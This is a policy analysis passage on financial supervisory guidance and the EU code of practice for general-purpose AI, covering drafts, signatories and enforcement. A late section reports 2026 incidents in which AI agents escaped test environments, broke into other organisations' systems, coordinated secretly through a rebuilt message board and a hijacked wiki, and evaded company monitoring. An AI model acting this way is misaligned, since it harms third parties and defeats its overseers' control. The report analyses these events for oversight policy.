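Such lending has grown a great deal since. White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit* says that banks have largely replaced direct corporate lending with loans to intermediaries, including private credit funds, which are nonbanks that lend directly to companies without a public market. The law firm attributes the change partly to the rules regulators imposed after the financial crisis. In June 2026, members of Congress questioned bank regulators about the risks of private credit (Campbell 2026, *Lawmakers press bank regulators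 on private credit risks*). In August, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova 2026) reported research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade and that information about the market was limited.

Guidance about leveraged loans does not account for all of the growth in private credit. Binding rules also made many kinds of lending more expensive for banks, and there were other causes, such as investors' search for higher returns. A loss of 5.4 percentage points of one market, by value, is small compared with the growth of an industry now worth more than a trillion dollars.

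Officials disagree about what to conclude from that growth. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called it a sign that regulators burdened banks too heavily, Banking Dive reported. Martin Gruenberg, a former head of the FDIC, has pointed out that some of the nonbanks carry a lot of debt and have close ties to banks. Both can be right. Easier requirements for banks would probably bring some lending back to them, and stricter oversight of nonbanks would reduce the advantage of moving lending there.

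Risky services could similarly move outside AI safety requirements if those requirements applied only to the largest developers. A smaller company might adapt an openly available model and offer a service that the large developers had decided was too risky. A regulator's influence over that company would depend partly on what the company needed from firms covered by the requirements. Nonbanks still needed banks' money, which gave bank supervisors some indirect influence over them. A regulator would have similar influence over a company that rents computing power from a large developer, but not over one that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines.

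### How the guidance ended

Senator Pat Toomey raised the legal challenge by asking GAO whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning it. The agencies had not sent the guidance because they did not think it was a rule. They argued that it created no binding standards, was neither certain nor final, and only explained how they would use their existing powers.

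In its decision of 19 October 2017, GAO accepted that the guidance was a general statement of policy and did not determine the outcome of any bank's examination. But the Act uses the broad definition of "rule" in the Administrative Procedure Act, which includes an agency statement meant to "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy" in the future. A policy statement fits that definition even if nobody has to obey it. GAO also quoted a sponsor of the Act, who had told Congress it would cover policy statements and guidelines.

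GAO found only that the agencies should have given Congress the chance to reject the guidance. It did not find that they had secretly made binding law or that they should have used notice and comment, and judges apply different tests to those questions. GAO had no power to cancel the guidance.

In September 2018 the three agencies and two others issued a joint statement on the role of supervisory guidance in general. A&O Shearman's *Banks could remain cautiously optimistic after leverage guidance clarification* suggested that the statement might partly be a response to GAO. The agencies confirmed that guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not take enforcement action over departures from it. They did not withdraw the leveraged lending guidance or send it to Congress.

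The OCC and the FDIC rescinded the guidance on 5 December 2025, eight years after GAO's decision. Their stated reasons in OCC (2025) were that it was "overly restrictive", had caused banks to lose significant market share, and had pushed lending beyond the reach of regulators. They said it had also covered some loans they never meant to include, such as loans to companies with good credit ratings. They also acknowledged that nobody had submitted it to Congress.

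The claim about market share goes further than the research supports. Banks' leveraged lending rose for more than a year after the 2013 guidance, and the later loss of market share was concentrated in a few large banks. The complaint that the guidance applied to the wrong loans is more convincing, because the agencies had never said exactly which loans they meant.

Both agencies replaced the guidance with eight general principles. A bank should still define a leveraged loan for itself, consider whether the borrower can reduce its debt over a reasonable period, and check the borrower's projections against its past performance. The agencies dropped the six-times-earnings test and the expectation that a borrower could repay half its debt in seven years. Examiners will still review banks' lending, but they have fewer published standards to apply. This gives banks more freedom but may make it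 harder for them to predict what an examiner will criticise. The agencies promised to use notice and comment for any further guidance on the subject.

The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC in withdrawing the leveraged lending guidance. White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* noted that it had taken no action, and a week after the announcement Winston & Strawn's *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2025) said it had not indicated whether it would follow. It is unclear whether it has done so since. Mayer Brown considered it an open question whether the Federal Reserve's version had any legal effect. In the meantime, one banking group could face two policies, because the OCC may supervise its national bank while the Federal Reserve supervises the bank's holding company.

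There is no good evidence yet on how lending has changed since the rescission. Winston & Strawn doubted that the rescission alone would change much. Banks have spent a decade building relationships with private credit funds, and their own lending limits may outlast the document that prompted them. Regulators have also proposed reducing the capital banks need for certain corporate loans and securities backed by loans. *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) reported in September that this could make financing private credit more attractive to banks. If the proposal becomes final, researchers will struggle to separate its effects from those of the rescission.

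Researchers could compare state banks that the FDIC supervises with those that the Federal Reserve supervises, over any period in which only the FDIC had dropped the guidance. If leveraged lending grew faster at the FDIC's banks, the old guidance had probably still been limiting it. The comparison would be of little use for the largest lenders, though, because most belong to groups that several agencies supervise.

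### Guidance on banks' own models

Banks use statistical models to make decisions, such as models that estimate whether a customer will repay a loan or that spot fraud. If a model is wrong, or if staff use it for something it was not built for, the bank can lose money or treat customers badly. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on managing this risk, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

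The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people who understood a model but had not built it should look for its weaknesses and have enough influence to get them fixed. They were supposed to examine whether the model's theory and data made sense, monitor whether it kept working as conditions changed, and compare its predictions with what later happened. Banks were also meant to keep a list of all their models and record who was responsible for each.

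Banks took the guidance seriously. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that banks and their suppliers relied heavily on it, and an opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, describes it as the framework that every major bank used. This is weaker evidence than the studies of leveraged lending, because nobody has shown what banks would have done without the guidance, and large banks have their own reasons to check whether their models work. Because the FDIC adopted the guidance late, researchers could examine whether banks under the FDIC began to test their models more thoroughly after 2017, and whether banks under the other two agencies had already done so.

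The three agencies replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew two related documents, one on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 document on credit scoring. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based, meaning that a bank should put more effort into the models that could do the most damage. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* explains that the new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

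The new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. The agencies explained that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI is still covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A machine learning model that scores loan applications would therefore fall under the guidance, but a chatbot that summarises them for a loan officer would not. It is less clear how the guidance would apply if the bank fed the chatbot's summaries into the scoring model.

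Generative models are harder to test with the 2011 methods. A bank can compare a forecast of loan losses with the losses that occurred, but a document may have many acceptable summaries, with no single correct one to check against. Banks also often buy access to a model from a developer that does not disclose the training data and may update the model at any time. These are good reasons to write different guidance for generative AI, but they are also why banks might want guidance soon.

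Banks must still operate safely in the meantime, and the opinion article on regulators' silence argues that they must manage a technology even if the guidance leaves it out. Another, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the answers alone, especially for agentic AI. Many large banks will probably keep applying the 2011 methods where they can, because they already have the staff and procedures.

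The OCC's announcement said the agencies planned to request information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request does not seem to have appeared yet. In 2021, the same three agencies and two others had asked about banks' use of AI in the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The FDA has also held back final guidance in fast-moving fields, but drug companies, unlike banks, had drafts to work from.

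The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's financial firms, chose to issue guidance early, publishing draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that include generative AI and AI agents. Firms would list where they use AI, judge how much harm each use could do, and apply stricter controls to the riskier uses. Like the FDA's draft on AI evidence, these steps could still apply as models change, but they leave room for disagreement about how much testing is enough. If Singapore's firms behave as US banks did with leveraged loans, many will wait to see what supervisors ask for before making the expensive changes.

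## How did the EU write its code for general-purpose AI, and what did the drafts do?

EU legislators put a few broad duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act and left the details to a code of practice because the models were changing too quickly. US bank supervisors excluded generative AI from their 2026 guidance for the same reason. Independent experts published three drafts of the EU code between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

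### Why the Act leaves the details to a code

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

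- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack

The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough, what level of risk is acceptable or how long a delay is undue. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes this breadth as deliberate, because detailed rules could be obsolete before they applied. But broad duties leave companies unsure how to comply. EU product law usually solves that problem with harmonised standards, which take years to write.

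The duties for general-purpose models were due to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the first draft, argues that this deadline ruled out the usual procedure. Few companies had experience managing such models, and the science of testing them was young. Article 56 therefore required the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that took international approaches into account.

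The Article 55 duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. According to Soder and Prović, the drafters expected the duties to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time, but about 33 models already exceeded the threshold in July 2025. They call this a discrepancy, although it may be smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models.

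### What signing gives a provider

The duties apply whether or not a provider signs the code. *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, an overview by the law firm Freshfields, calls this arrangement "comply or explain". The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A more definite benefit comes from Article 101 of the Act, which requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under a code when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

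The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit of signing when it calls it a "presumption of conformity", as CSIS's account of harmonised standards also shows.

Suppose two providers run the same tests, one under a harmonised standard and the other as a signatory to the code, and the AI Office thinks the tests are too weak. The Office would have to presume that the provider using the standard had complied until the Office could show otherwise. It would not have to presume that the signatory had complied, although it might struggle to explain why it had accepted the code as adequate.

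The code may still be the easiest way for most providers to comply. It indicates how the Commission is likely to read the Act, and Soder and Prović expect other ways of complying to attract closer scrutiny. Providers also had a reason to help finish the code. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* (2025) explains that the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

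### How the drafters worked

The AI Office chose 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs, partly for their independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance, and together wrote the safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

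According to CSIS, the AI Office first leaned towards drafting the code in private, but opened the process after public and political pressure. About 1,000 participants attended the first plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. More than two-thirds were individual experts and academics, 21 percent were from industry and only 4 percent were model providers.

These percentages understate the providers' access, because the providers also had their own workshops. One was held on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, according to Lacourt's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). CSIS predicted that the most important discussions would happen in these workshops, since the providers would have to carry out the measures. Civil society groups waited longer for similar treatment, and the chairs were still planning extra workshops for them in March 2025,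 according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

Participants had little time to comment. They had two weeks for the November draft, which drew 354 responses, and just under four weeks over Christmas for the December draft, which drew 336. They had 19 days for the March draft. The final version was due on 2 May 2025 and came ten weeks late.

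The December and March drafts include notes that explain many of the changes and often identify the group that wanted them. These notes are the best evidence of who influenced the text, but the drafters wrote them and had a reason to appear responsive to everyone. The final version has no such notes, so it is harder to tell who prompted the changes after March.

### Four measures from draft to draft

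| Measure | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six | Five | Four | The same four, plus any the provider identifies in a required search |
| Outside assessment before release | Expected for every model | Only if the model might add new risk or the provider lacks expertise | Required unless the model is as safe as one already on the market | Much as in March |
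| Reporting of serious incidents | Incidents and near misses, with no fixed deadline | Incidents, with near misses optional | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Similar deadlines |
| Provider's check on whether it followed its own safety framework | Every year | Suggested every six months | Mostly dropped | At least every year |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In December the drafters merged automated research into loss of control. In March they moved discrimination to a list of risks that providers might consider, alongside privacy and child sexual abuse material.

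In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters said they wanted to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. They thought other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt better with the remaining risks. They did not credit any group with suggesting the change.

Civil society groups objected strongly. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organisation CDT, argued that the drafters had excluded risks that the Act's introduction recognises. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) warned that outside assessments would also become narrower, because assessors would look only at the risks a provider had selected. *EU AI Act* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, instead described two of the four remaining categories as among the most problematic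 and raised concerns about the effect on smaller organisations.

The Act gives some support to both sides. It defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas even a fairly weak model can discriminate against job applicants. But the definition also lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that count. The final text is a compromise that keeps the four compulsory risks, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms, but also requires a provider to list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. A provider must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

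**Outside assessment.** Article 55 does not explicitly require anyone outside the company to test a model. The Decoder's news report *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* noted that the November draft went further than the Act on this point. Providers feared that outside testing would become a form of prior approval, and argued that there were too few qualified assessors. Other participants wanted outside testing to be compulsory.

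The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) limited outside assessment to models that might add new risk and to providers without enough expertise of their own. It also clarified that a provider could disagree with its assessors and still release the model. The March 2025 draft made outside assessment the default again, but it gave providers until November 2025 to find assessors and let them reject any who would not protect trade secrets.

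The main exemption in the March draft was for a model at least as safe as one already on the market. To qualify, the new model could not score higher than the existing one on tests of dangerous abilities or have additional capabilities. Companies some months behind the leader could often use this exemption, but it was hardly available to a company releasing the most capable model in the world. This is a sensible way to use a small number of assessors, but it relies on the earlier model having been safe.

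Under the final text, a provider can also go without outside assessors if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Any assessors it finds must have adequate access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code is ambiguous about how much access is adequate.

**Serious incidents.** Participants broadly agreed that providers should report serious incidents, and their comments mostly made this measure stricter. They asked for clear deadlines, and in March the drafters adapted the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. A provider would have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for grave physical harm to a person and fifteen for most other serious harm. The drafters also raised the record-keeping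 period from 12 months to 36, because participants had found 12 too short.

The provider must describe its approach to managing severe risks in a safety framework. In November the drafters proposed that each provider check every year whether its framework was adequate and whether the provider had followed it. Many participants, especially providers, complained that the more detailed December version would create too much paperwork. The drafters removed the check on past conduct in March, then restored it in July. Under the final text, a provider must list any times it did not follow its framework and explain why.

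The drafters weakened or dropped several other measures:

- In November, the safety report that a provider sent to the AI Office had to match the one it used internally. The drafters removed this after respondents warned that company lawyers might start vetting safety research.
- In December, providers had to publish their frameworks and reports, with sensitive details removed. From March they had to do so only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing risk.
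- The drafts contained a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. The final text has none, and Soder and Prović say the EU whistleblower directive that it refers to would probably not protect employees in the United States.

The providers' objections had an effect, but the providers did not win every argument. The July text is stricter on outside assessment than the December draft and stricter on self-assessment than the March draft. It is also stricter on incident reporting than either of the first two drafts.

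### The final safety chapter, step by step

Samwald and colleagues organise the safety chapter around the life of a model. A provider goes through roughly these steps:

1. It notifies the Commission that a model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk. Within four weeks of doing so, and at least two weeks before release, it must have approved its safety framework. It sends the AI Office an uncensored copy within five business days.
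2. During development, it runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computing power.
3. Before release, it identifies the model's systemic risks and works out how each could lead to harm.
4. It analyses each risk by testing the model, reviewing outside evidence and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Outside assessors take part unless an exemption applies.
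5. It compares the results with the limits in its framework and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
6. It sends the AI Office a report explaining its assessment and its decision to release the model.
7. After release, it monitors the model, reports serious incidents and reviews its framework at least once a year. Near misses can make an earlier review necessary.

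The provider must also forecast in its framework when it will build a model more dangerous than any it already has. This could give the AI Office useful warning, although a company may not know the date or may prefer to sound cautious.

The code is much more precise about procedure than about how much risk is too much. Each provider chooses its own risk limits and must justify them. In December the drafters wanted providers to define risk levels on a comparable scale where possible, but they dropped this in March because it conflicted with letting providers define the levels in different ways. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore both follow the code even if only one released its model.

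### What companies did before the text was final

The leading developers' safety frameworks resemble the code in many ways. The companies may have followed the drafts, the drafters may have copied the companies, or both may have drawn on earlier commitments.

There is good evidence that the drafters copied company practice. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI published one that December, about a year before the first draft of the code. Soder and Prović say the code's framework mirrors these policies while adding details such as risk thresholds that companies must set in advance. The drafters wrote in March that publishing frameworks and reports was already common in the industry, but CSIS had written in late 2024 that risk management systems were not yet common practice. Both can be fair, because a few leading companies had such systems and many others did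 not.

Earlier commitments also contributed to the resemblance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, major developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The drafters listed these commitments among their sources, and the European Commission's March draft cited one of them as the model for a measure on government involvement in companies' decisions. Meta and xAI published their frameworks in February 2025, while the code was being drafted. Because companies had accepted that deadline in Seoul, the timing is not evidence that the drafts influenced them.

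It is harder to find a company that changed its conduct because of a draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives the dates of five companies' frameworks. OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025 and Anthropic on 14 May, both between the March draft and the final text. Some of their changes moved away from the draft, although the timing would fit early compliance. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, five weeks after the drafters had kept manipulation on their compulsory list. Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders, whereas the March draft called for protection against insider threats.

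These two changes show that the companies felt free to depart from the draft on matters they cared about, though the draft may still have influenced other parts of their frameworks.

Google DeepMind's revision of its framework on 22 September 2025 looks more like compliance. It added harmful manipulation to the risks covered, less than two months after Google agreed to sign the code. By then the code was final and the legal duties applied, so the revision was not a response to a draft. Google may also have had its own reasons for adding the risk.

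The clearest preparation based on a draft came from outside the companies. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, used the March draft to write an example framework that any developer could adapt. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) updated it in August to match the final code, which shows that work based on a draft may need revising. What appears to be the older version, also titled *Safety and Security Framework*, has a section on "safely derived models", a category from the March draft, while the August version has one on "similarly safe or safer models".

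Large providers' most visible response to the drafts was to bargain. Several said they would not sign the December version, according to Slaughter and May. A code with few signatories would have embarrassed the Commission, so this threat gave the providers some influence. Drug companies that need the FDA's approval have no equivalent threat, which may be one reason they prepare for a draft while AI developers try to change it.

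Researchers could learn more about the drafts' influence by looking for their unusual details in company documents. Most frameworks would mention cyberattacks and biological weapons even if the EU had never written a code. But the March draft asked providers to advertise publicly for outside assessors for at least two weeks, and to offer researchers free access credits after release. If several companies had adopted these practices in spring 2025 without having planned them earlier, the draft would be the most likely cause. Companies may also have made unpublished internal changes, such as keeping better records. The available evidence is equally consistent with developers making easy changes early and leaving harder ones until later, and with developers mostly ignoring the drafts.

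### Who signed and who refused

By 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, more than twenty companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic said the code reflected principles of transparency and safety that it had long supported. OpenAI and Mistral had committed to the code within about a week of its publication, too soon to have changed much in response to the final text.

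Google signed the code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He was particularly concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it had to show in its own way that it met the duties on transparency and copyright. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and called the copyright chapter an overreach. Its decision suggests that some companies found the safety measures easier to accept than the copyright ones, perhaps because the safety measures were closer to what those companies already did.

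Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still had its own safety framework, which it had revised on 14 July, four days before Kaplan's announcement. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories at the start of August 2025.

Every provider had time to prepare, whatever it had decided about the code. The AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began had until August 2027 to comply, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

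## What has the EU code done since enforcement began?

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the four months since, it has mostly asked companies questions, many about subjects the code covers in more detail than the AI Act does. It has not announced any fines. The code's hardest test has been incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and interfered with other organisations' computers.

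### What the AI Office can do

The Act provides a series of steps, which Christoph (2026) sets out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

1. The office can ask a provider for documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. The provider must give it access, which can include the source code.
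3. It can require the provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3 percent of turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

Article 101 of the Act sets a single maximum fine, which also covers incomplete answers (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Christoph instead gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent of turnover, for providers that withhold information.

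Before the second and third steps, the office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding without a new statute and close the matter. To fine a provider, though, the office has to show that the provider broke the Act, not just the code.

### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says they show that the office expected providers to have prepared during the previous year. On this reading, providers should already have checked whether the Act covered their models, drafted their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or started complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers,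 so it knows the requests well, but it also benefits if compliance sounds urgent.

The Commission asked AI providers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not send them to every provider, because it had already been talking closely with some. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

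The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Many providers had published only a thin summary or none at all, although this duty had applied to new models for a year. Some may have been relying on the extra time that the Act gives to older models. A summary takes little work to write, but publishing one may help copyright owners sue. That risk probably explains the delay, which would otherwise seem to contradict the idea that developers make easy changes early.

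The requests are the best evidence so far on whether the code is binding in practice. The question about outside evaluators is especially informative because the code goes further than the Act on this point. If Mätzler is right about the office's expectations, a company that refuses to sign still has to match the code chapter by chapter. The Commission's guidelines add to the pressure because, according to Christoph, signatories will receive more trust, while other providers can expect more requests and will have to give more detail.

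Meta was still staying out of the code in May 2026, according to Christoph. The code seems to have become the office's usual starting point for questions without becoming impossible to refuse. The answer would be clearer if a non-signatory used a different method and the office had to decide whether it was good enough.

### The summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a security evaluation and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them do well in the evaluation. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* reports that two OpenAI employees described a related episode at a security conference in August. Separate copies of a model had used an internal software tool as a message board to share ways of getting around their restrictions. OpenAI removed the board, but a model that was still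 running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the activity, which an outage revealed about two months later.

Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Outside researchers then found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring. The agents made about 18,000 posts there and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment.

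The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Both companies gave it documents voluntarily. The AI Office decided these were not enough and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. One subject of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

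In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

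People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Did the code already cover the problem?

Samwald and colleagues finished the code a year before these incidents became public, and they had anticipated much of what happened. The code's compulsory list of risks includes loss of control and cyberattacks. The code also requires providers to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. After the first report, a provider must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the cause within 60 days of resolving it.

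The table compares the problems with the code's text.

| Problem | What the code already has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked other organisations during tests | A first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Certainty that the Act covers tests of unreleased models |
| Agents secretly coordinated | Incident monitoring and special communication protocols for agents, as examples of safeguards | A requirement to use those particular safeguards |
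| The company's monitoring missed the activity | A duty to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers | A deadline that can start before the company notices |
| Nobody showed that the wiki takeover caused harm | Near misses as a possible reason to reassess a model | A clear deadline for reporting such an event |
| Models may be getting harder to monitor | Less readable reasoning, as an example of what to report to the AI Office | A limit on how unreadable the reasoning may become |

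The code's reporting deadlines depend on the company's own monitoring, because they start only when the developer finds out about an incident. A developer that never finds out faces no deadline. Suppose agents break into another firm's computers on 1 March and the developer finds out on 1 May. A first report by 6 May would meet the code's deadline, even though it would come more than two months after the break-in.

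OpenAI filed a report on the wiki, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when it arrived. The Next Web pointed out that the code sets no obvious deadline for cases where agents misbehave without causing measurable harm. OpenAI had promised its own framework for disclosing such events, which might fill this gap, but only for OpenAI.

The bigger problem is that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released. Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty, and lawyers raised similar doubts in October. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act anyway, according to Euractiv. But another company might decide it had no duty to.

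However, the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has also accepted that some duties of model providers relate to the development stage, according to the legal research service Lexis+.

The code may offer another way around the exemption. A serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can oblige a signatory to reassess a model that is already on sale. The AI Office could therefore ask whether OpenAI and its competitors reassessed their released models after the break-in. The Act clearly covers those models because they are on the market.

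The code therefore may cover the summer's events better than the statute behind it. This is useful while companies cooperate, but in a dispute, a signatory that hid an incident during testing might be found to have broken no law, even though it had violated the code.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. A revised code could set a deadline for reporting harmless but worrying behavior. Küsters suggests that the code or new guidance explain how companies should report incidents that occur during testing. But if the lawyers are right about Article 2(8), only the legislature can make such reporting compulsory.

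Stricter wording on readable reasoning might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident either. According to Küsters, the records of some test runs appear to show that the models recognised their actions were illegitimate. The difficulty was finding those records among millions of others in time to act.

### Guidance about the code

The code was supposed to make the Act's broad duties more specific, but it now needs explaining too. One example is its eighth commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. On this point, the Act requires only that the provider assess and mitigate the risks.

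The code sets out four responsibilities for managing risk and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be adequate. A board committee oversees risk management. Senior managers, such as the head of research, are responsible for the risks that their own work creates. Another senior manager, who does not run research or products, monitors how they handle those risks. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks the whole risk management process for the board.

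On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment. It examines the wording, related law and purpose of each measure, much as a court would interpret a statute, and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then recommends what companies should do first and gives a detailed checklist for dividing up the four responsibilities.

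The October report came more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began. A company that had already reorganised its management to fit the code may find that its changes do not match the checklist. Such documents could be influential because signatories agreed to interpret the code in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The office could therefore change signatories' commitments without reopening the code. It is unclear whether the report counts as such guidance.

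Other documents have come out of the code or the duties behind it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need. A provider can go without outside evaluators if it cannot find suitable ones, so a strict definition of "suitable" could leave more models without an outside check.

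In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents. It stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal, says it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. The Commission's help service for the Act has listed the parts of the code that deal with AI agents, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

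Companies have begun to describe their work in the code's terms. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. OpenAI also has an online form where outsiders can complain about its compliance with the copyright chapter, which is a small but real change. The statement is weaker evidence of change, because on the day OpenAI published it, Commission officials were publicly discussing how the company's agents had escaped its controls.

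### Who checks what companies declare?

In November, three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders about this weakness, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers where necessary, including fines and removal from the market.

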